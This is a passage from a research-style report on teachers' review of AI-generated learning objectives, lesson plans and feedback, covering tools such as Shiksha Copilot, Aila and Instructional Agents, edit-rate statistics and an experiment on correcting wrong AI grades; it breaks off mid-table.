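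Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two kinds of automatic judges, from more than one company, on marking work against a rubric. Their errors were correlated too, even with the companies' more powerful models.

People may nevertheless treat the second AI as an independent check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about science articles, of which about 70% were correct. One group could consult the article. Another was told that "a different AI will check the answer" and saw its explanation instead. The group with the AI explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for the group with the article. Combined with each group's overall accuracy, these figures imply that people accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers when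 they had the AI explanation and about a quarter when they had the article. The group with the AI explanation also reported more trust in the AI that had written the answers.

This was close to a worst case, because the researchers had prompted the second model to justify each answer. ARCHED's engine is supposed to find problems, but a checking feature can raise trust before anyone looks at its results. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), one participant took the presence of functions such as "double check" as a sign that the tool's makers cared about reliable data.

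The engine's objections are therefore probably more useful to a teacher than its approval. An objection gives her a specific possible problem to check against the objective's wording. Approval may only mean that both components missed the same problem. Analyzing the listed objectives also can't show her an objective that neither component produced.

### Objectives the teacher had not considered

A generated list can improve a course as well as narrow it. A teacher who has taught cell division the same way for ten years might see "Evaluate the evidence that a chemical disrupts mitosis" and realise that her students could do it. The example of the 12 objectives leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the teacher knew all 10 needed objectives in advance. One of the 4 extras might be better than an objective on her own list.

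*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* recommends varied options partly for this reason, and there is some evidence that people like having them. In *Choice Over Control* (Dang and colleagues, 2023), people felt more in control with writing tools that offered three AI suggestions at a time than with tools that offered one, and they found the suggestions more helpful and diverse. However, *ABScribe* (2023), which reviews this and similar work, notes that several suggestions at once help people find ideas but slow them down, and that people tend to pick from the list because writing an instruction takes more effort. They may therefore feel more in control while contributing fewer ideas of their own.

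The options may also be less varied than they look. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. If that holds for objectives, asking a second chatbot for ideas will add less variety than asking a colleague.

Whether a list improves coverage depends on what the teacher would have done without it. Suppose the list contains 8 of the 10 needed objectives. A teacher who would have thought of 7 on her own, including one that the model missed, can get 8 by only picking from the list, or 9 by adding her own ideas. A more experienced teacher who would have thought of all 10 loses two if she only picks from the list. She would keep them if she wrote down her own objectives first.

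## Where to place review points in course design

Once a teacher has chosen her objectives, a model can write the outline, the lessons and the tests. The designers of planning software decide at which of these stages the model must stop for her approval.

| Stage | What the teacher approves | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What students should be able to do | All the later stages |
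| Outline | The topics, their order and the time for each | Lessons and tests |
| Lesson | Explanations, examples and activities | Quiz questions on the lesson |
| Assessment | Questions, answers and marking schemes | Marks, and decisions about what to teach again |
| Release | The whole package | What students receive |

Some tools ask for one approval at the end, and others ask at several stages.

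### How a flawed objective spreads

Learning Zone, a Microsoft tool that generates lessons as slides, has its review point near the end. According to Microsoft, each AI-generated slide has a purple dot next to its preview until the teacher opens and reviews it, and a reminder appears if she saves the lesson before reviewing every slide. A late review helps because the teacher sees all the material together and can notice when two activities repeat each other or the lesson is too long. The software also interrupts her only once.

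If a teacher reviews only the finished unit, a mistake in an objective carries into the materials based on it. Suppose a class that already knows the stages of mitosis gets the objective "List the stages of mitosis", which is used to create 5 lessons with 4 quiz items each. A teacher who reviews the objectives first only has to change one sentence. By the time the unit is finished, the flaw affects the objective, 5 lessons and 20 quiz items. A mistake in a single quiz item would affect only that item.

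Late repairs take less time with AI than they did by hand, since a model can rewrite all 20 items in minutes. But the teacher then has to review the new items, and she may lose changes she made to the old ones. A flawed objective is also harder to notice at the end. All 20 items match it, as constructive alignment requires, so checking them against it will reveal nothing wrong. She would have to question the objective itself while reading a quiz.

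An early review can't replace later ones, because later steps can introduce new errors. For example, an answer key may be wrong even when the learning objective it tests is sound.

### Revising objectives before the lesson plans exist

Shiksha Copilot, the Indian tool whose curators rewrote many of the AI-generated objectives, puts its first review point as early as possible. Varuvel Dennison et al. studied it between December 2024 and March 2025, with 23 curators and 1,043 teachers. It works in five steps:

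1. A model drafts the objectives, and a curator revises them and adds any that are missing.
2. The model writes an English lesson plan from the revised objectives, using passages from the state's textbooks. The plan follows the five phases that Karnataka's education department requires: engage, explore, explain, elaborate and evaluate.
3. A curator reviews the plan one content block at a time, rating each block and revising it where necessary.
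4. A second model translates the plan into Kannada, the state's main language, and a Kannada-medium curator corrects the translation.
5. Teachers open the finished plan and make their own copies, which they can adapt.

The objectives were often superficial, and the curators revised them extensively, as in the lesson on reflection of light. Once the objectives were better, curators edited only about 4% of the content blocks in the English lesson plans.

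One curator, who had worked on 42 plans, said that an expert teacher was "definitely required" for the objectives. The curator thought the plans needed less expertise because a regular teacher could spot the two or three small things that needed changing.

This is good evidence for reviewing objectives early, though not proof. Varuvel Dennison et al. had no comparison group of plans generated from unrevised objectives, so it's unclear how much worse those would have been. The textbook passages may have kept the plans sound even without revised objectives. Few edits can also mean that reviewers weren't strict, and some curators edited far more than others. But general reluctance to edit can't explain the whole pattern, since the curators revised the objectives heavily.

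The English versions of the Kannada plans had already passed review, but translation introduced new errors, such as a word for spectacles where the lesson meant mirrors. Kannada curators changed nearly every block. A tool therefore needs a review point after any step that is likely to add errors, even if a person has approved everything before it.

### Pausing within a lesson

Aila is a free lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that provides teaching materials for schools in England. *The pedagogical thinking behind Aila, our AI lesson planning tool* (Clark, 2024) contrasts it with tools that plan a whole lesson from little information. Oak designed Aila to pause during planning because the teacher knows what her class will find difficult or enjoy.

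In the version of Aila that Oak National Academy described in a government record in December 2024, the teacher sees a chat on the left of the screen and the lesson in progress on the right. She starts with a subject, a lesson title and a key stage (England's term for an age band). Aila then looks for similar lessons in Oak's collection, and she can choose one as the basis for her own.

Oak National Academy's *Getting started with Aila* lists ten sections that the teacher works through:

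1. Lesson details
2. Learning outcome, written as an "I can..." statement
3. Outcomes for each "learning cycle", a smaller part of the lesson
4. Prior knowledge
5. Key learning points
6. Misconceptions
7. Keywords
8. Starter quiz
9. The learning cycles themselves, with explanations, checks, practice and feedback
10. Exit quiz

According to Oak National Academy's *How to use Aila, our AI lesson assistant* (2026), Aila pauses at key points and prompts the teacher to review what it has generated. The teacher can ask for changes in the chat or use a "modify" button, which has offered options such as "make this harder". The teacher can't download the lesson until all ten sections are complete.

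Oak National Academy's *Aila FAQs* (2026) also recommend that teachers start with the lesson outcome and the learning cycle outcomes, because these shape the rest of the lesson. They advise teachers to mention pupils' needs or reading age early, so that Aila can account for them. If a teacher waits until the exit quiz to mention that half her class reads well below the expected level, she may have to change the keywords, explanations and practice tasks as well as the quiz.

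These pauses give the teacher many chances to intervene, but she could reach the download button by agreeing to each suggestion without reviewing it. Aila also plans one lesson at a time, so none of the pauses is designed to reveal a gap in the unit, such as a missing lesson on using a microscope, even if all 12 lessons in it are sound.

There is little evidence on whether the pauses produce better lessons than a single review would. Benton (2025), in *How is Aila impacting teacher lesson planning practices, workload and expertise?*, writes that the step-by-step approach makes the final plan more tailored to teachers' needs. This is plausible, but Oak's research consisted of surveys and interviews with people who already used Aila and had no one-click version to compare it with.

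Clark, Dowland and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Evaluation*, collected 2,249 lessons that users had made with Aila and 2,736 that Aila had produced without user input. These lessons provide some of the material needed to test whether teachers' involvement improved the results, but the case study instead examined how well an automatic evaluator could judge quiz questions.

### How much quality the extra involvement buys

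*Instructional Agents* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. In this system for university courses, several AI agents play roles such as teaching faculty, instructional designer and programme chair, and together write a course's objectives, syllabus, slides, lecture scripts and assessments. The system has four modes, which differ in what a person contributes and when.

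In autonomous mode, the user enters the name of the course and the agents do everything else. In catalog-guided mode, she also supplies a catalogue of background information, such as what the students already know, how long the course lasts and which policies apply. In feedback-guided mode, she reviews material after the agents finish it and suggests improvements, and the system then reruns that part. Full co-pilot mode also uses the catalogue and pauses after every subtask so she can approve the result, ask for changes or give guidance for the next step.

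Yao and colleagues generated five courses in each mode. Five people with teaching experience rated each course by how much editing it would need before use. A score of 3 meant moderate revisions, 4 minor revisions and 5 minimal edits. The scores below are averages across the five courses.

| Mode | Person's time per course | Score for objectives | Score for all materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 0 minutes | 3.55 | 3.01 |
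| Catalog-guided | 10–15 minutes | 4.01 | 3.52 |
| Feedback-guided | 20–30 minutes | 3.78 | 3.45 |
| Full co-pilot | 30–45 minutes | 4.13 | 3.74 |

Full co-pilot mode had the highest average in all five courses, so more involvement helped. But most of the gain came from the catalogue alone, which raised the overall score by 0.51 points and took a person 10 to 15 minutes. Adding a pause after every subtask raised the score by another 0.22 points and took roughly 20 to 30 minutes more. A teacher who has to write the catalogue from scratch may need longer, though she could reuse much of it for her next course.

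In the table, full co-pilot mode, which pauses for review at each stage, scored 0.29 points higher than feedback-guided mode, which takes comments afterwards. This isn't a fair test of timing, because only the co-pilot mode had the catalogue. To separate the two effects, Yao and colleagues would have needed a fifth mode with the pauses but no catalogue.

The scores are also only estimates of editing effort, and don't measure how long instructors would have spent or what students would have learned. All five courses were in computing, on subjects such as data mining and machine learning, and the model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. A current model's output would probably need fewer corrections, but someone would still have to give it information about the students.

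Another experiment in the study supports this. Materials made by a single agent scored 2.33 on average, while those made by the full team of agents in autonomous mode scored 3.01. The slides improved greatly, from 1.23 to 2.79, but the objectives hardly changed, from 3.48 to 3.55. Adding the catalogue then raised the objectives to 4.01. Agents that divide the work and comment on one another's drafts can apparently fix many bad slides, but they can't infer what students already know from the name of a course.

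### Why three checks may be little better than one

Approval at every stage seems safe because the teacher has several chances to catch each flaw, but the extra chances help less if she misses the same flaws each time.

If three reviewers check the same material independently and each misses 40% of the flaws, 6.4% of the flaws get past all three. Of 100 flaws, the first reviewer misses 40, the second misses 16 of those, and the third misses 40% of the 16.

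Suppose one teacher approves the objectives, then the lessons and then the quizzes. If she accepted "List the stages of mitosis" because she thought recall was the right goal, she has no reason to object when the lessons have students practise recall and the quizzes test it. If she misses the same 40 of 100 flaws at every check, 40% get through, just as they would with a single check.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. The rates below are invented, but they show how quickly the benefit of extra checks shrinks.

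| Chance of missing a flaw again after missing it before | Flaws remaining after three checks |
|---|---|
| 40% (independent checks) | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% |
| 70% | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 19.6% |
| 90% | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 32.4% |
| 100% | 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 40% |

The calculation covers only flaws present from the start. An error that first appears in the quiz gets only one check, no matter how many stages came before it.

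A later check adds most when it brings in something new, such as a different reviewer, the syllabus or the results of last week's test. Developers can also try to make an automatic check more independent. Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools*, describe a separate AI agent that checks Aila's output for unsafe or sensitive content. They don't show it the teacher's request or the instructions given to Aila, so that neither can influence its scores.

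This independence means the agent lacks context that might matter. It also checks each section as Aila produces it, before the rest of the lesson exists. A lesson titled "weapons of mass destruction" might be blocked on its title alone, even though the finished lesson could be a suitable one for 15- and 16-year-olds on the ethics of such weapons, needing only a note to the teacher about sensitive content. When the Oak team ran the agent on complete lessons, its ratings often differed from those it had given section by section.

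Teachers can have the same difficulty with early reviews. The objective "Critique two research papers" may look far too hard in a list but be achievable with the short extracts and guiding questions in the lesson. A teacher who rejects it at the first stage never sees that lesson. An early approval is therefore best treated as provisional, and the software should make it easy to revisit it.

An automatic check can also disagree with teachers in ways that don't help them. In the study of quiz questions by Clark, Dowland and colleagues, an AI evaluator and experienced teachers scored how well the wrong answers in 311 multiple-choice questions would challenge students. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.17, and it rose to 0.32 after the researchers added the teachers' reasoning to the prompt. Even then, the evaluator gave lower scores than the teachers on 62% of the questions.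 The researchers prefer an evaluator that is too strict because it is more likely to flag real problems. That makes sense for developers testing a tool, but a teacher who gets a warning about most of her quiz questions will probably stop reading the warnings.

### The cost of extra stops

A course of 30 lessons with ten sections each has 300 sections. A teacher who spends one minute reviewing each section needs five hours. Reviewing ten objectives at three minutes each takes half an hour, and a mistake in any of them can affect several lessons. If she has only an hour, she should probably spend the first half of it on the objectives.

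Regenerating material adds to the instructor's review work. Instructional Agents uses feedback mainly to regenerate the material and doesn't allow precise edits to specific content. An instructor who objects to one example on a slide may get a new version of material she had already checked, and have to reread it to see what else changed.

Adding review points can also make each one less effective. After nine good suggestions in a row, it's natural to approve the tenth without checking it. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment had to decide on every suggestion separately and still accepted most of the flawed ones. If a designer adds a review point for every paragraph, teachers may approve many of them with little review.

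It therefore makes sense to require a deliberate decision at only a few stages and make edits optional at the rest. Objectives are the strongest candidate because so much depends on them. The outline is another because it sets the order of teaching and is short enough to compare with the syllabus in a few minutes. Few other materials depend on assessments, but they also need review because students use them directly. For this reason, Shiksha Copilot's curators took extra care with assessment questions, and they often had to correct multiple-choice answer options.

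Explanations and activities may need a less formal check, because the teacher will go through them anyway when preparing the lesson. This only holds if she prepares from them, and a supply teacher who receives the plan ten minutes before class has little chance to. A final look at the whole package is still worthwhile for finding repetition and gaps.

The right number of review points also depends on the job. A teacher who wants one more practice task for an existing lesson doesn't need to approve a new set of objectives. Small jobs like this are common. In a trial summarised in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend...*, teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons, perhaps partly because they seldom needed to plan a whole lesson from scratch.

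### Central curators and class teachers

Someone other than the class teacher can do some of the reviewing. If a curator spends 30 minutes improving a set of objectives and 100 teachers use the resulting plan, the work averages 18 seconds per teacher. If each of the 100 did this alone, it would take 50 hours in total, and many would know less about the subject than the curator. This is a strong argument for central curation where teachers are short of time or have to teach subjects they never studied.

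But a mistake that the curator misses reaches all 100 classes. Only one curator reviewed each of Shiksha Copilot's plans, so the result depended heavily on who that was. A second curator would have cost little per teacher and could have focused on the objectives and assessment questions.

Curators also don't know the students. Shiksha Copilot's plans included material for beginner, intermediate and advanced students, but the levels didn't always match the classes. One maths teacher found that the beginner material for 11- and 12-year-olds relied on number skills that the class was still learning. Another teacher would trust AI to choose examples from the region, but not to deliver effective lessons, because "it doesn't know the background of my students". Curators with more expertise wouldn't solve this problem. Several teachers pointed out that even experienced colleagues struggle to judge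 students' levels without regular contact.

Local examples had similar limits. One teacher liked a science lesson that explained rust through the salty air of coastal Karnataka, but examples from one part of the state didn't always mean much to students in another. Most teachers felt able to fill such gaps themselves.

The two kinds of reviewer are therefore suited to different decisions. A curator can check the syllabus coverage, the science and the answer key, since these are the same for every class. The class teacher can better judge whether her students are ready for an objective, which ones need more time and what to leave out. She can also check the curator's work independently, as long as she doesn't assume that an approved plan must be right.

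For review to work, a teacher needs to see the objectives as well as the finished plan, and her changes to them have to carry through to the lesson. In the Shiksha Copilot study, all 1,043 teachers could edit their copies of a plan by hand, but only 146 could regenerate a plan after changing its objectives, partly because of the cost of running the AI. The other 897 had to rework the explanations, activities and questions themselves if they decided an objective was too hard for the class.

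## How often teachers change AI drafts

Teachers in the Shiksha Copilot study changed about 1.5% of their lesson plans in the tool. Varuvel Dennison et al. calculated this from the tool's logs, which also cover the curators who reviewed the plans earlier. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) provides the other main set of edit rates, for AI-drafted comments on students' answers.

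| Who reviewed | What they reviewed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shiksha Copilot curators | 7,744 content blocks in English lesson plans | 4.1% |
| Shiksha Copilot curators | Content blocks in 26 plans that AI had translated into Kannada | 94.4% |
| Shiksha Copilot teachers | About 5,540 plans based on the curators' versions | 1.5% |
| Teachers using Tutoria, a feedback tool | 1,349 comments on students' answers | 22.2% |

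Some rows in the table count plans and others count blocks. A plan counts as changed if the teacher altered anything in it. The English plans had about eight blocks each, so the 314 blocks that curators edited could have come from as many as a third of their English plans. The gap between curators and teachers is therefore wider than it appears in the table.

None of the rows covers learning objectives. Curators said the AI-generated objectives needed extensive edits, but Varuvel Dennison et al. give no edit rate for them, and no other study appears to give one.

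### What curators changed

About 70% of the curators' edits to the English plans only affected formatting, such as line breaks, bold type and punctuation. The other edits changed the content of 92 blocks, or 1.2% of the total. They clarified explanations, brought material closer to the curriculum and corrected errors.

Good drafts would explain these low numbers, and the curators rated 96% of the blocks suitable for classroom use. But the same curators made the edits, so their ratings aren't independent evidence that the drafts were good. A curator who skimmed a plan would probably rate it highly and also leave it unchanged.

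Edit rates varied more between curators than between subjects. Individual curators changed from 0% to 16.67% of their blocks, while subject averages ranged from 0.82% in social science to 6.16% in English. The most extreme rates may belong to curators who handled few blocks, but the overall spread is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Some of the variation could reflect the lessons, since each curator worked on different plans. However, some curators described themselves in interviews as stricter than others, and the edits to English lessons were largely a matter of taste. At least one curator gave the same rating throughout. A project could probably halve its edit rate by recruiting more lenient curators, without improving the AI.

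When curators edited a block in the Kannada plans, they changed only its formatting 2.5% of the time. The translation model had confused the word for multiplication with a similar one, left English words in Kannada sentences, and translated some phrases so literally that they made little sense.

The heavy edits to the Kannada plans are only partly reassuring about the English plans, because an unsuitable activity is harder to spot than an unnatural sentence, which anyone fluent in Kannada would notice at once. The Kannada sample was also small, and a separate group of curators reviewed it.

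### What teachers did with the finished plans

Teachers edited 85 (1.5%) of the plans they made from the curators' versions. Curators had already corrected those versions, so this rate doesn't measure how often teachers would edit a draft straight from a model.

Teachers also saw problems with some of the plans they didn't edit. Of the plans they rated, they said 13% needed some improvement and another 2% didn't meet their requirements. If the rated plans were typical, teachers saw problems with about ten times as many plans as they edited.

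One explanation is that teachers made their changes outside the written plan. Experienced teachers told Varuvel Dennison et al. that they often adapted plans in their heads and added material from training sessions, colleagues and WhatsApp groups. An English teacher with 18 years' experience said a single lesson takes 10 to 15 class periods to teach, but teachers submit only a one-page plan for it. Newer teachers tended to follow the written plan more closely, so any flaw left in it was probably more likely to reach their students.

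Many teachers also needed the plans as paperwork, because education authorities require them to submit lesson plans in a set format. Preparing a plan used to take 45 to 90 minutes, but with Shiksha Copilot most teachers finished in under 15. Some schools accepted a printout, while others still wanted a handwritten copy, and teachers could make changes while copying that the log didn't record. A teacher who only wanted a document for the file had little reason to edit it, so in that case the edit rate is almost no evidence of what happened in the lesson.

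When teachers plan may also affect how much they edit. About 61% of users made all their plans in a single day, often because they couldn't find time on ordinary school days. A teacher who prepares a ten-week term in one sitting doesn't yet know which students will struggle in week eight. She can only adjust the plans for them later, and by then she may have a printout and no reason to reopen the tool. Most teachers also used the tool on smartphones, which are awkward for editing a long document.

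But single-day users can't fully explain why so few plans were edited. They made an average of 2.6 plans each, compared with 9.8 for users who returned on other days, and produced less than a third of the total. Even if returning users made all 85 edits, they would have changed only about 2% of their own plans.

Varuvel Dennison et al. conclude that the low edit rate doesn't indicate passive acceptance or blind trust. The interviews support this for some teachers, but it's unclear for how many. The researchers interviewed 22 teachers, 10 of whom were "power users" with access to extra AI features. The partner organisation had given this access to only a small minority of teachers, chosen by how much they used the tool, so the interviewees were probably more engaged than the average user. The researchers also didn't compare the plans with what happened in class.

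### Comments on students' answers

In Tutoria, a teacher first marks a student's short answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. A language model then drafts a comment, which the teacher can send as it is, edit or replace. Borchers and colleagues analysed 1,349 drafts and the comments that 117 teachers sent, and found that the teachers had accepted 77.8% of the drafts unchanged.

Teachers varied widely in how often they edited drafts. Just under half never edited one, while the most active tenth edited roughly two thirds of theirs. Some of the teachers who never edited may have had few drafts to edit. The average was 11.5 drafts per teacher, but a small number of heavy users account for much of that. If every teacher had the same 22% chance of editing each draft, 47% of those with only three drafts would edit none.

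Teachers mainly shortened the AI-drafted comments they edited, from an average of 48 words to 41. The share containing detailed explanations or advice also fell, from about 60% to 48%. In a few cases, the teacher seems to have disagreed with the AI's judgement. One replaced congratulations on a correct answer with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another kept the praise but added a warning about plagiarism.

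Borchers and colleagues didn't measure whether students learned more from the edited comments. A shorter comment is easier to read, but it may leave out an explanation that a struggling student needs.

These drafts were comments on individual answers, so the acceptance rate may not apply to lesson plans or objectives. The drafts averaged 43 words, and the teacher had just marked the answer, so she could check a comment in seconds. A lesson plan takes much longer to read, and she may not find out whether it suits the class until she teaches it, so she might review plans less carefully. But an objective affects weeks of work, so she may take more care over it than over one comment.

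Tutoria's teachers also marked the answers before the AI used those marks to draft comments, so a teacher who accepted a comment unchanged had still decided for herself whether the answer was right. A teacher who accepts an AI-generated objective without having chosen a topic or level has contributed much less.

### Changes made in conversation

Teachers can change a chatbot's draft without editing it themselves, by asking the chatbot to revise it. Suppose a biology teacher asks for a lesson on cell division, tells the chatbot to replace the labelling task with a comparison of mitosis and meiosis, and copies the new version into her plan. Researchers who compare the final AI draft with her plan will find no edits, even though she changed both the activity and its level.

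Such exchanges are common, according to Alex Liu's dissertation, *AI-Powered K-12 Instruction* (2026), which analysed thousands of conversations between educators and a chatbot. It describes repeated cycles in which educators specify what they want, repair what they get and check the result. An edit rate based only on finished drafts would miss most of this work.

The best recent figures on how much teachers use AI planning tools are in *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on the platform Colleague AI. The company behind the platform co-wrote the report with University of Washington researchers. Between September and December 2025, 2,891 teachers in 12 Washington State school districts used the platform. They averaged 12 sessions of about 18 minutes each, although most used it lightly and a smaller group used it heavily. Lesson planning features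 made up at least 60% of use in every district.

Teachers who used the tool often were more likely than others to follow up on the AI's replies, for example by asking for changes or rejecting an answer. They may have learned to do this with practice, or teachers who like to refine drafts may be more likely to keep using the tool. Esbenshade and colleagues don't report how many drafts teachers accepted or edited.

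The researchers found that the AI's replies regularly brought in topics the teachers hadn't raised, such as how to adapt a task for different students. They present this as a benefit, and it may be one, since a teacher might have forgotten to ask. But the additions also give teachers more to review, and the logs don't show whether teachers used them, deleted them or never read them.

Conversations were much shorter in a trial in Turkey. For *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave teachers at a chain of middle and high schools an AI tool for their work. The median conversation had only two prompts from the teacher, and 66% of the logged conversations were for producing materials such as homework, tests and syllabuses, according to publicanpolicy's *The Classroom AI Reality Check*. Sungu, quoted in FutureEd's *From the Field*, suggests that teachers may be "using AI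 to delegate the task".

Half of these conversations involved very little revision in the tool, since two prompts leave room for only one request and one correction. But the number of prompts is a poor measure of control. As publicanpolicy points out, teachers may have revised the material afterwards. A teacher who describes her class, the syllabus and the previous lesson in her first prompt may also need fewer corrections than one who types only "worksheet on cells".

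The number of prompts per conversation also depends on how researchers count. Stanford SCALE's *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions* describes over 150,000 prompts that teachers wrote in more than 15,000 chat threads on another platform, SchoolAI, in October 2024. The mean is roughly ten prompts per thread, but a few very long threads can raise a mean considerably without affecting the median. The sample also left out anyone who used the platform on only one day. Teachers in the two countries may therefore have behaved more alike than the figures of two and ten suggest.

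The platform in Liu's dissertation offered educators optional next steps, such as turning an answer into a worksheet, which they could accept with a click. They accepted only a small fraction of these. Ignoring a suggestion and leaving a draft unchanged were both the most common responses, and both required teachers to do nothing. Low edit rates may therefore partly reflect what happens by default, as well as what teachers think of the drafts.

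### What teachers say about checking

Teachers describe more checking than the edit rates suggest. For *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed 23 educators between November 2023 and February 2024. Many said they limited the risk of false information by using AI only for materials they could review before students saw them. "We always double check," one said. Ten of the 23 had personally noticed false or nonsensical output, so those ten were reading at least some of it.

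Another educator said that rewording ChatGPT's text sometimes took more work than writing from scratch. Someone in that position may discard the draft and write her own. Discarding a draft is a strong use of control, but a study that only compares drafts with the materials based on them would not count it.

Review can also affect a lesson without changing the draft. One teacher noticed before class that an AI tool had failed to generate content about people who weren't white. The teacher used the activity anyway and added questions at the end to help the class discuss why the tool was biased. This kind of review wouldn't appear in a log of edits to the AI's output.

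*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) reports the most relevant interviews on learning objectives, held with 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. Nine would let AI draft lesson plans or do more of the planning, but none of the 13 accepted AI-drafted objectives. Ten limited AI to formatting objectives, suggesting ideas or checking the wording, one didn't use it for objectives, and the other two gave no clear answer. One teacher let AI propose activities and draft the order of the lesson, but decided herself what her pupils should learn.

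Farooq and colleagues explain this by the role of objectives in planning. Teachers can check an activity against the objective, but they have to choose the objective first. This is a good explanation, and it fits the curators' heavy editing of objectives in Karnataka. One problem with the evidence is that the interviewers asked about using AI to *format* objectives, which may have steered teachers away from discussing whether they would let it write them.

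Writing their own objectives also doesn't guarantee that teachers control the lesson. A teacher might write "Compare mitosis and meiosis" herself and then accept AI-generated activities in which students only memorise definitions and never practise comparing the two.

One of the 13 teachers described a check in enough detail to estimate an edit rate. He had AI generate a 12-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. If he replaced all the others, he changed between 67% and 75% of the draft. He kept using AI for tests and checking them against the book. Shiksha Copilot's curators needed to make far fewer changes, perhaps partly because that tool retrieved passages from the state's textbooks before writing. Equally careful checking could therefore produce different edit rates with different tools.

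Self-reports are weak evidence here because few people want to tell an interviewer that they hand out material they haven't read. Teachers may be franker about their colleagues. A government-school teacher with classes of 50 to 70 pupils predicted how teachers would act when they return from other official duties to a month of missed lessons: "We won't even consider whether the effect is negative or positive." This teacher was among the most cautious AI users in the study, so the remark was about others, but it is still a useful contrast with "we always double check".

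No large survey from 2026 appears to measure how often teachers check AI-generated plans. Large surveys mostly cover AI use. For example, publicanpolicy reports that three quarters of almost 3,400 teachers surveyed in New South Wales, Australia, used AI to develop curriculum resources. The closest result on checking, from Wespieser's English data, covers only people who don't use AI.

Nearly every teacher would probably answer yes to "Do you check AI output?", whether they work through every answer in a quiz or glance at the headings. It would be better to ask about the last AI-generated plan they used, what they compared it with and what they changed. In Wespieser's data, asking about the most recent lesson gave a much lower figure for AI planning than asking about use in general.

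### Why an edit rate doesn't measure review

An edit rate depends on how many items a teacher reviews, how many of them have flaws and how many of those flaws she fixes. If she picks items to review without knowing which are flawed, and edits only to fix flaws, then:

edit rate = share of items reviewed × share of items flawed × share of flaws fixed in reviewed items

Very different situations can therefore produce the same rate. Each row below starts with 1,000 content blocks and ends with 40 edits, a rate of 4%, which is close to the rate for Shiksha Copilot's English plans. The other numbers are invented.

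| Situation | Blocks reviewed | Flawed blocks at the start | Share of flaws fixed in reviewed blocks | Blocks edited | Flawed blocks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, full review | 1,000 | 40 | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| Poor drafts, one block in five reviewed | 200 | 200 | 100% | 40 | 160 |
| Poor drafts, full but careless review | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |

All three situations have an edit rate of 4%. With good drafts and full review, students get no flawed material. In the other two situations, 16% of the blocks are flawed when they reach the class.

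Real edit rates are even harder to interpret, because people also edit things that aren't flawed. Most of the changes to Shiksha Copilot's English plans were to formatting, so the total is a poor measure of how many serious problems curators found. Teachers may also start with the parts they trust least, so someone who checks a fifth of the blocks could find much more than a fifth of the flaws.

Changes in the edit rate over time are also hard to interpret. If a school's rate falls from 20% to 5% in a year, the teachers may have become less careful, or the school may have switched to a better model. A minimum edit rate would be a bad target because teachers with good drafts could meet it only by making unnecessary changes.

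### What data would tell the cases apart

Farooq and colleagues suggest recording AI output alongside teachers' edits to find out how much teachers check. This would be a clear improvement on interviews alone, but it would measure only changes. To measure checking, researchers would also need to know whether teachers reviewed the material they left unchanged.

The simplest addition is an independent audit, in which subject experts could take a random sample of 100 blocks that reviewers had accepted without edits and count the flaws. With good drafts and full review, they would find none. In the other two situations in the table, 160 of the 960 unedited blocks are flawed, so the experts would find about 17. Some of the experts should know the class or have detailed information about it, so they can spot material that doesn't suit it.

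Researchers can't tell from an audit whether a teacher skipped most blocks or read them all carelessly, because both can leave the same number of flaws. Software could help by recording which blocks she opened and for how long. If she spent five seconds on a 400-word page, she didn't read it properly on screen, though she may have printed the plan and read it on paper. A longer time proves less, because she may have left the page open while doing something else. Researchers could also ask a smaller group to review plans aloud, although people probably check more carefully when they know someone is listening.

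Seeded errors are useful because researchers know exactly how many there are and don't have to rely on experts to find them all. If a reviewer catches only 20% of them, the reading data can help show whether the reviewer skipped most of the material or read it without noticing the problems.

The variation among Shiksha Copilot's curators needs a different test, such as having two curators review the same plans separately. If one changed 1% of the blocks and the other 15%, the difference would come from the curators, not the lessons. An expert who didn't know which curator had made each change could then judge how many of the changes were worthwhile.

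To track changes made outside the tool, researchers would have to collect the slides, worksheets and notes teachers used in class, and observe some of the lessons. Comparing these with the AI-generated plans would show how many of the plans left unedited in the tool teachers had followed as written, adapted elsewhere or filed without using.

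## Whether teachers correct AI output that is wrong

Researchers can test whether teachers correct AI mistakes by deliberately putting errors in the AI's output. Wrong grades are the easiest errors to set up, because a researcher can compare the grade a teacher gives with the one the work deserves. The largest experiment of this kind is therefore about grading.

### Wrong grades from an AI or a colleague

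*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in her own subject, a list marking each of its five answers as right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10 that someone had supposedly already given. The 5 was too harsh for about half the teachers, whose student had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, whose student had one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either an AI grading system or a colleague. She then entered the grade she thought the work deserved.

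The outcome measure is the "grading fairness gap", the difference between the teacher's grade and the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

| The grade of 5 was | Fair grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
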